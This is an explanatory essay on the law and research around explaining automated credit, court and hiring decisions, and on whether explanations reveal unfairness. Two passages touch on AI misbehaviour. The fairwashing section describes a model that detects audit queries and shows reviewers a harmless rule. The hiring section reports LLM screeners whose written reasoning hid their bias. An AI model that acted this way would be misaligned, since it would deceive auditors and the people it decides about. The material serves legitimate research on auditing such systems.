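American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used machine learning to make credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, and the reasons must be more specific than a failure to reach the lender's minimum score.

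The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, so the law requires a kind of faithfulness. But it requires very little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A typical notice is therefore a list of a few short phrases.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty still holds when a model is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for its decisions. On this view, a bank that couldn't give its reasons for refusing Clara shouldn't have used its 500 trees to refuse her.

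The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and withdrew 66 other documents the same day. Under the agency's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the agency must not enforce or rely on the documents.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and withdrawing a circular does not repeal either. Two weeks after the withdrawal, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, updated its article on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). In Bovens's terms, the bank still has a duty to explain itself, but one of the forums has become less likely to ask for an explanation, so an applicant who receives an uninformative notice may have to sue.

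### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

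The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", though the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation.

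CK went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert wanted CK to have the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check the company's account.

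The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't qualify. A company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. The explanation is mainly meant to let people give their side and contest the decision. For a case like CK's, the CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

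Because of the words "actually applied", a post-hoc explanation that has little to do with the computation wouldn't meet the standard, however clear and plausible it was. But CK would find it hard to tell such an explanation from a true one, so the Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify what the company told her. The CJEU didn't give her a general right to the expert's list. It said that a company which claims that the information is a trade secret, or contains other people's data, must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

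This division of labour is sensible because CK gets an explanation she can read, and a court can get the material it needs to check that explanation. But the check depends on the court appointing an expert and on the applicant being unusually patient. CK's dispute was about a phone contract, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment.

The GDPR right also might not cover Tom, because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the bank could say that its loan officer made the decision. The CJEU made that argument harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. By the same reasoning, the rule would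 probably still apply if the officer signs whatever the model recommends, but it might not if the officer reconsiders each case. These rules may also change. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR in August 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further. *Article 86*, whose official text is on the AI Act Service Desk's website, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

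An officer's signature therefore doesn't remove the right to an explanation, and the bank has to explain how the decision combined his judgement with the model's estimate. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

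This right, set out in Article 86, appears to apply already, though it is hard to be certain. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of them. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit models is 2 December 2027. However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not amend it. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 is unchanged.

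A bank could still resist a request by arguing that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed until then. Tom could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the Act.

The amended Article 111 gives the bank a stronger argument. With some exceptions, it applies the Act to high-risk systems in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, it seems to exempt every private lender's existing credit model from Article 86 until someone redesigns it after December 2027. A court might read the two articles differently, but for now Tom would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

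A loan applicant may have a better option under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the directive lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what the directive requires, though not everyone accepts this.

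### What Tom's notice leaves out

Now suppose Tom's file is correct and he did miss a payment. In his notice, the bank lists the two inputs with the largest Shapley values, "missed payment" and "high debt".

Both reasons in Tom's notice are true. But an applicant from another postcode with the same missed payment and high debt has a predicted risk of 0.50 and gets the loan. If Tom asked the bank why that person got a loan and he didn't, which is Doshi-Velez and colleagues' third question, the only honest answer would be his postcode.

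The notice leaves this out because the bank ranked its reasons by size. A small contribution can decide a case that is close to the limit, and in Tom's case any one of three changes would have been enough:

| Change | New risk | Decision | What Tom could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.25 | Lend | Wait until the payment is too old to count |
| No high debt | 0.35 | Lend | Pay off some of what he owes |
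| Another postcode | 0.50 | Lend | Move house, or object to the use of postcodes |

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons when a lender uses credit scores, but doesn't settle which reasons the lender should pick. One method is to pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants. Tom's Shapley values keep the same order when the bank measures them from the average applicant, so a notice with two reasons again omits the postcode.

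The lender may instead compare Tom with applicants who only just passed. In this model, those applicants have a risk of 0.50. Like Tom, they all have a missed payment and high debts. They differ from him only in postcode, so his postcode would be the main reason on his notice.

The bank's choice of explanation method can therefore determine whether Tom hears about his postcode, even if the bank doesn't intend to hide anything. It may have kept the default setting in its software. If a model has only three inputs, the bank can avoid this problem by listing them all. That wouldn't work with hundreds of inputs, because a list of hundreds of reasons would be no more use to Tom than the formula was to CK.

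### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argued that lenders and others should tell people what would have led to a different decision. They thought this could help a person understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change in order to succeed next time.

Their method searches for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired result. If *x* is the real applicant's data, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the output the applicant wants, the program looks for the data *x*′ that minimises

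*λ* ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises outputs far from the desired output *y*′, and *d* measures how much the data would have to change. The program increases *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, so that a change in income can be compared with a change in age.

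To do this, the program only needs to run the model on different data, so nobody has to read the model's 500 trees. The result is short enough to fit in a letter and reveals little of what the bank wants to keep secret. Anyone with access to the model can easily test whether the result is faithful by entering the changed data and looking at the output. The CJEU's suggestion in CK's case is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

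A counterfactual would improve on Tom's notice if it mentioned his postcode. But "you would have got the loan if your debts had been lower" is equally true, and so is the same statement about his missed payment. Each changes a single yes-or-no input, so unless the bank weights the inputs differently, the method provides no basis for choosing between them. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which would help Tom if one of them mentioned his postcode.

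### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticised counterfactuals and American reason lists together. Both highlight a few inputs and withhold the rest, and both are useful only if certain assumptions hold:

- *Inputs correspond to actions.* Tom can pay off debts, but he can't go back and make a payment on time. If he works fewer hours to retrain for a better job, his income will fall before it rises.
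- *The data show how hard a change is.* Moving house and paying off a debt may be equally small changes in the bank's data and very unequal ones in Tom's life.
- *Changes matter only for this decision.* Moving to another postcode might get Tom the loan but leave him two hours from his job.
- *The model behaves simply and stays the same.* By the time Tom has paid off his debts, the bank may have retrained its model and changed the limit.

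Barocas and colleagues also objected to the power these explanations give the lender. The lender could steer applicants towards changes that suit it, or away from reasons that embarrass it. To pick the most helpful reasons for Tom, it would need to know a lot about his life, and would then be making choices for him in the name of respecting his autonomy. If it told him everything, he could choose for himself, but competitors might be able to reconstruct the model.

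*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that being two years older won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false, and she couldn't tell from the suggestion.

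One proposed solution is an "explanation card", which tells people how far they can rely on its advice. An example card for a decision tree trained on German credit data advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that this advice holds only while the applicant has no checking account and keeps more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. Changes in housing or other loans don't affect this advice, but a new job or another dependant might.

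The card is better than the suggestion alone because applicants would not guess that opening a checking account could ruin their chances of getting a loan. A bank could go further and promise to lend to anyone who makes the suggested change within, say, a year. That would protect applicants if the bank retrained the model in the meantime.

Neither measure deals with the lender's power to choose which reasons to give. The most practical advice for Tom is to pay off some debt, and his debt is also the reason least likely to embarrass the bank. Such advice is about how Tom can change to satisfy the bank's rule, which it takes for granted. To be accountable, the bank must defend the rule, and the postcode is the most important thing in the file for that purpose, although Tom can do almost nothing about it. A notice may therefore give Tom excellent advice and still do little to make the bank accountable.

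Requiring lenders to disclose every input that would have reversed the decision by itself would be a partial remedy. Tom would then learn about all three. The rule would work less well for someone so far above the limit that no single change would be enough, and those cases would need an auditor who could examine combinations of inputs. It would also leave open whether the bank should use the postcode, which depends partly on whether using it treats some groups unfairly.

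### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Tom's notice might also persuade him to give up. Research from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests that explanations can have this effect in court. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. They then answered questions on seven-point scales:

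| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a feeling that the process was fair. Respect was the most important part of that feeling, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand decisions about them.

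Explanations that discourage appeals can benefit people, because appeals are slow and expensive, and someone who learns that a ruling against them was sound is better off not appealing. Courts also owe people reasons, whatever effect those reasons have. But higher courts find out about mistakes through appeals, so an explanation that deters people with good cases makes the lower court less accountable.

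The average intention to appeal can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings against people, of which 20 are wrong, and half of the people appeal whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court then starts giving explanations, and appeals fall from 50 to 40. This could happen in very different ways:

| | Wrong rulings appealed | Sound rulings appealed | Mistakes among rulings nobody appealed |
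|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Explanations that reassure everyone | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Explanations that reveal mistakes | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 2 of 60 (3%) |

The press release gives no separate results for sound and unsound rulings, so the study's main finding is consistent with either kind of explanation. A description of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of how the AI had reached its recommendation, even though the description tells someone little about whether the court got their own case right. This suggests general reassurance, which may still have been reasonable for people who had imagined something much worse. If explanations reduce the intention to appeal mainly by making people feel respected, a polite explanation with little truth in it might reduce it nearly as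 much.

A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), found a similar pattern. In one of its two experiments, a hybrid type of explanation raised people's trust more than the other types did, but no type made their trust more appropriate in either experiment.

People who imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one, and there is little evidence about people who have lost. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted handling had affected anyone with a real case in the UK justice system. A court that introduced explanations could start to fill this gap by asking judges to re-examine a random sample of the rulings that nobody had appealed. If the explanations were helping people recognise mistakes, the share of wrong rulings in that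 sample should fall.

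## Can explanations show that a model treats people unfairly?

The bank's emergency-loan model has no input for ethnicity, but it could still discriminate against an ethnic group because it uses a postcode group, and people of different ethnicities often live in different places. To find out whether it does, the bank needs a fairness review, which examines whether a model treats groups or individuals differently without justification.

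### What a fairness review measures

Suppose the applicants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B. A reviewer looks at 100 people from each group who, like Tom, have missed a payment and have high debts. In group A, 60 of them live in the postcode group, compared with 20 in group B. The bank refuses these 80 people because their predicted risk is 0.55, above the limit of 0.52. The other 120 have a predicted risk of 0.50 and get the loan. Suppose also that the predictions are exactly right, so that 55 percent of the people in the postcode group would default and 50 percent of the others would.

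| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a missed payment and high debts | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 60 | 20 |
| Approved | 40 | 80 |
| Would repay | 47 | 49 |
| Would repay, but refused | 27 | 9 |

The simplest measures compare selection rates. *Statistical parity* requires

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

Here the two rates are 40 and 80 percent, so the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb from hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

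The ratio of approval rates depends on which applicants the reviewer counts. Suppose a quarter of all applicants in each group have both a missed payment and high debts. The bank refuses nobody else, so it refuses 15 percent of all applicants in group A and 5 percent in group B. The approval rates are 85 and 95 percent, and their ratio is 0.89, which passes even though refusals are three times as common in group A.

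Other measures compare error rates. *Equal opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The bank refuses 27 of the 47 people in group A who would repay (57 percent), but 9 of the 49 in group B (18 percent). A real bank would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

A reviewer can also check whether the bank treats similar applicants alike. One test finds the applicants most similar to Tom and counts how many got the same decision. Another changes only Tom's ethnicity and checks whether the decision changes. The emergency-loan model always passes the second test because ethnicity isn't one of its inputs.

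A more demanding version of the test changes a person's ethnicity along with whatever follows from it. For Tom, the reviewer would ask where he would live if he belonged to the other group, which requires a theory of why people live where they do. Some critics doubt that this question makes sense. They argue that things like where people live are part of what belonging to an ethnic group means in a society, so nobody can change one and hold the other fixed.

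*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, many of them incompatible. For example, the bank's predictions are equally accurate for both groups, but its error rates are very unequal. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites proofs that if groups' true rates differ, a model can't in general have accurate risk estimates, equal error rates and equal selection rates for every group.

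This result doesn't excuse the bank, because the refusal rates of the two groups differ by 40 points while their true default rates differ by 2 points (53 percent in group A and 51 percent in group B).

### How a small attribution can accompany a large disparity

A reviewer who looked only at explanations like Tom's, where the postcode has a Shapley value of 0.05, would probably think that it was a minor matter. Averaging the values separately for each group seems to confirm this:

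| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Missed payment | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| High debt | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Postcode group | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Average predicted risk** | **0.53** | **0.51** | **0.02** |

The attributions correctly describe the predicted risk, but the disparity arises when the bank turns that risk into a decision. The limit lies between 0.50 and 0.55, so a difference of 0.05 in predicted risk decides every one of these cases. If the limit were 0.56, the bank would lend to all 200 people, and if it were 0.48, the bank would refuse them all. Either change would remove the disparity without changing any of the attributions.

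An input can also have a large attribution without creating any disparity. In the table, a missed payment adds 0.25 to everyone's risk, so it doesn't separate the groups. Reviewers who start with the largest attributions could spend their time on the wrong input, so explanations can't replace group statistics.

They can add something once the statistics have revealed a disparity. The refusal counts don't tell the reviewer which input is responsible, but the last column of the table does. The reviewer can then ask whether the postcode is a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected trait such as ethnicity. This takes three checks:

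- *Does the input predict the trait?* Of the 80 people in the postcode group, 60 belong to group A (75 percent). Of the other 120, only 40 do (33 percent).
- *Does the model use the input?* The attribution of 0.05 shows that it does.
- *Does the disparity shrink without it?* If the bank switches the postcode off, everyone's risk is 0.50 and all 200 people get the loan.

An explanation answers only the second question. The first requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which a lender may not have, and the third requires running the model again.

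Removing a proxy from a larger model may not be enough. If the bank removed the postcode and retrained the model, the new version might use the applicant's nearest branch instead.

### Why a reassuring explanation proves little

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted what 175 articles said about explanations and fairness into seven claims. They found that many of the articles didn't specify what kind of fairness they meant or how an explanation would help achieve it.

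A low attribution for a protected trait does not guarantee statistical parity, although some articles treated it as a guarantee. In the emergency-loan model, ethnicity has an attribution of exactly zero, yet the bank refuses three times as many people in group A.

It is also unsafe to infer that a model is unfair because it uses a protected trait, since it may be fairer than one that ignores the trait. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from a standardised test. Some students can pay for coaching and retakes, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this. Similarly, people use different language to attack different groups, so a hate-speech detector may work better and more fairly if it takes the targeted group into account. If developers remove the group from such a model because an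 explanation highlighted it, the model may learn the majority's patterns and apply them to everyone.

Whether the bank may use postcodes is partly a moral question. In this example, people in Tom's postcode group do default slightly more often. Someone may find the penalty acceptable if they think this difference reflects those people's own choices, but may object if they think it reflects decades of discrimination in jobs and housing. An attribution can't settle that disagreement.

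A dishonest bank could also produce misleading explanations on purpose, which researchers call *fairwashing*. LIME and SHAP rely on unrealistic altered copies of applicants. The bank could build a model that detects these copies and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

Popoola and Sheppard generalise this trick. They argue that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is an unfair model that gets the same explanations as a fair one. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. This seems right if certifying means proving. But the trick only works if the model can distinguish the reviewer's queries from real applications. A reviewer who has the bank's records of real decisions can count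 the refusals, which the trick doesn't change.

Fairwashing doesn't require any trick. Deck and colleagues point out that when several models predict about equally well, developers could choose the one whose explanations look most innocent.

### Do people notice that a model is unfair?

The emergency-loan model's unfairness is fairly subtle. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether people would notice much more blatant unfairness. They built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8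 percent of the time.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and asked each person to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note on who developed the model. The second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and the profiles and real exam results of three similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but it did not include the fact that the model used only race and gender.

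People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other two groups combined. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong (89.3 percent versus 75.3 percent), and they reported trusting it more than the people who saw the least did.

People who saw the least rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.8 in each of the other two groups, so accuracy figures alone may be enough to make a model seem fairer. Answers to three other questions, about gender, bias and ethics, didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule.

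Showing the similar candidates' real results was especially misleading. Most Black men in the data had passed the exam, so a reader could see a successful Black candidate and not realise that the model would have predicted that he would fail. Showing the model's predictions for those candidates would have been much more useful.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their 818 participants, most of whom had little or no experience of machine learning, looked at explanations of a loan model. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test, it recommended loans for 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. Each participant saw seven cases, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions.

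The first six surveys compared displays from existing explanation tools, such as LIME's bar charts and SHAP's plots. The researchers tested how well people understood the model by asking what it would decide, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed the decision each way. People who understood it better tended to trust it a little less (a correlation of −0.28).

Perceived bias accounted for this link. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives

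0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63,

the change in trust that runs through perceived bias. Comprehension had almost no direct link with trust once the researchers had allowed for this.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they added explicit numbers to charts that had left readers to infer how much each input mattered. In the second, they replaced the model with a fairer one that was slightly less accurate (79.0 percent against 81.4). In the third, they kept the unfair model and compared a simple display with a more complicated one that they expected to make the bias less noticeable. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

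| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit numbers | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complicated display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are encouraging, because trust fell when people understood an unfair model better and rose when the model became fairer. The third is worrying, because the complicated display raised trust about half as much as making the model fairer did, even though the model hadn't changed.

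These findings are compatible with Correll and colleagues' because the displays contained different information. The loan displays listed sex as an input and showed how it affected the decision, so someone who understood them could see what was wrong. In the bar-exam study, the extra information was about accuracy, scores and other candidates, so studying it carefully would not have helped a reader work out the model's rule. Readers need to see the inputs that drive the decision, and extra information that doesn't show them can make an unfair model look better.

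This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it directly. Researchers could test it by adding an attribution for race and gender to the bar-exam display that had the most information. If people still missed the discrimination, the amount of information would itself be a problem.

Both studies also involved traits that people readily associate with discrimination. Some of Kaufman and colleagues' participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were listed as inputs. A loan officer who reads "postcode group: +0.05" sees no such trait and may not know who lives in those postcodes.

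Self-interest also affected the results. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study trusted the model much more, and saw less bias in it, when they thought it would approve them for a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. An unfair model may therefore seem fair to the people it favours.

### When suspicion doesn't lead to better decisions

Someone who suspects that a model is biased still has to decide which of its recommendations to reject. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. A model gave them recommendations, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. For example, it might classify a female professor as a teacher.

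The researchers used two models that gave the same recommendations for different reasons. LIME highlighted gendered words for one model and words relevant to the job for the other. A third group of participants saw recommendations with no explanation.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that people considered the model less fair when the explanation highlighted gendered words. They also rejected more of its recommendations, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made their decisions more accurate.

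The explanations did change who suffered from the mistakes. Suppose the model labels 20 women as teachers and 10 of them are really professors. A reader who suspects bias but can't tell which labels are wrong relabels four of the women as professors. On average, two of these changes are right and two are wrong, which leaves eight professors labelled as teachers and two teachers labelled as professors. There are still 10 mistakes, but only eight of them follow the stereotype.

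In the experiment, highlighting gendered words narrowed the difference in error rates between men and women. Highlighting job-related words widened it, because people more often accepted recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. The two models' recommendations were equally unfair, so people were reacting to the highlighted words rather than the pattern of mistakes. Counting the mistakes by gender would have revealed the same problem in both models.

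Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that attributions don't reliably make outcomes fairer. Their experiment supports this for people who see one case at a time. A reviewer who also saw the error rates for each gender might use the attributions better, but they didn't test that combination.

### Showing people the group figures

If attributions can't replace group statistics, reviewers who aren't statisticians need to be able to read them. Verheyden and colleagues studied this ability in 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. They built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to candidates, using 10,000 invented candidates and planting biases by age, gender and language fluency.

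The dashboard displayed four measures for each group: its selection rate compared with the average, the selection ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, how often similar candidates got the same result, and how often changing a protected trait changed the result. It also combined these measures into a single fairness score, using weights that users could change.

When the researchers asked the 70 participants to choose a trait and find the group that fared worst, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, often naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and the other 14 were wrong.

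People's scores on a test of how well they understood the measures, taken before and after they used the dashboard, did not predict who would find the right group. The median score was only 39.6 percent before and 43.2 percent afterwards. People who spent longer on the task did better, and the successful participants were also somewhat younger. Human resources staff did no better than job seekers.

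The likely reason is that the dashboard shows which groups have the worst scores, so a reader can find the answer without knowing what the scores mean. This helps on a first look, but it is a much weaker basis for choosing between conflicting measures. The bank must make that choice if its overall approval ratio passes the four-fifths rule but its error rates differ widely between groups.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they said they were with fairness measures (0.51). A bank that let its most confident employee lead the review could easily choose someone who understands less than their colleagues.

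The dashboard had a page for investigating causes, where a diagram showed how the traits were related to each other and to the system's matching score. When the researchers asked which other traits might be causing a bias, only ten people used this page. Sixteen called it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Participants could usually find a disparity but had more trouble tracing it to a proxy, which is the task reviewers most need an explanation for.

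### Finding biased predictions one at a time

Attributions are better suited to testing whether a model treats like cases alike. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that detect hate speech. They took comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion and replaced the group with another, for instance "Muslim" with "Christian". They measured unfairness as

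| *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*′) |,

where *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its answer for the original comment, and each *f*(*x*′) is the probability it gives the same answer after a replacement. If the probability is 0.90 for the original and averages 0.60 for the altered comments, the unfairness is 0.30.

The researchers then checked whether the word that named the group had a larger attribution in comments where the model's prediction was more unfair. For comments about race, the correlation reached 0.66 with BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, and 0.32 with the newer Qwen3-4B. The results depended heavily on the explanation method, and a version of SHAP gave correlations of only 0.21 and 0.02 for the same two models. Methods that scored well on standard tests of faithfulness weren't reliably better at finding biased predictions.

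Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently did as well as replacing the groups mentioned in a sample of comments and measuring the unfairness directly. Attributions were also no better than chance at predicting which models had the largest differences in error rates between groups, although the differences in one sample of comments didn't predict those in a second sample either.

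Wang and colleagues also ran a small study of whether attributions help people detect unfairness. Annotators read 48 comments about race with different kinds of attribution and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between these ratings and the measured unfairness ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, depending on the attribution method.

The best method removed one word at a time and showed how much the output changed. It worked better when it didn't show whether a word made the model more or less likely to call the comment toxic, with a correlation of 0.43 rather than 0.34. Four of the six annotators said that this simpler kind of display made bias easier to detect. The method that people found easiest to interpret had a correlation of 0.12, so users liking an explanation isn't enough reason for reviewers to choose it.

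The study is too small to settle which method is best. The annotators also didn't rate the model's bias without an explanation, so it is hard to know how much the attributions helped. People who can replace the group mentioned in a comment and rerun the model don't need to guess from an attribution. Attributions save work when there are too many comments to test, or when nobody has a good list of replacements.

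### Language models that screen job applicants

A reviewer might hope to find bias by reading the reasons a language model gives for its decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this works with models that decided which job applicants to interview, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

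Earlier studies suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this stopped working when they added realistic hiring details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

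The models could also infer a candidate's race from clues such as the college they had attended. The reasoning the models wrote for each decision did not reveal the bias, but a reviewer who compared the interview rates would have found it.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by changing the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in these numbers that varied with race and gender, then adjusted the numbers so that candidates no longer differed along those directions. The remaining differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent, and the models otherwise performed nearly as well as before.

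This method is promising because nobody has to list every clue to a candidate's race in advance. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that can use a model only through its developer's website can't apply it. Deck and colleagues' warning about removing protected traits also applies. Ignoring race is reasonable when choosing whom to interview, but it could make a hate-speech detector worse.

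Asking a language model to look for bias in predictions isn't a good substitute either. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 4,000 of its own hate-speech predictions, and it flagged only 86 as biased. On average, those 86 were less unfair than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, flagging predictions that were on average about twice as unfair as the others. But picking the half of the predictions with the largest attributions for group words separated fair from unfair predictions far more sharply. Current frontier models might judge bias better than either of these models.

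### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

Explanations can themselves be unfair if they are less accurate for some groups than for others. According to research that Popoola and Sheppard discuss, methods such as LIME can approximate a model less accurately for minorities, because the data include fewer people like them and the model may behave less regularly for them.

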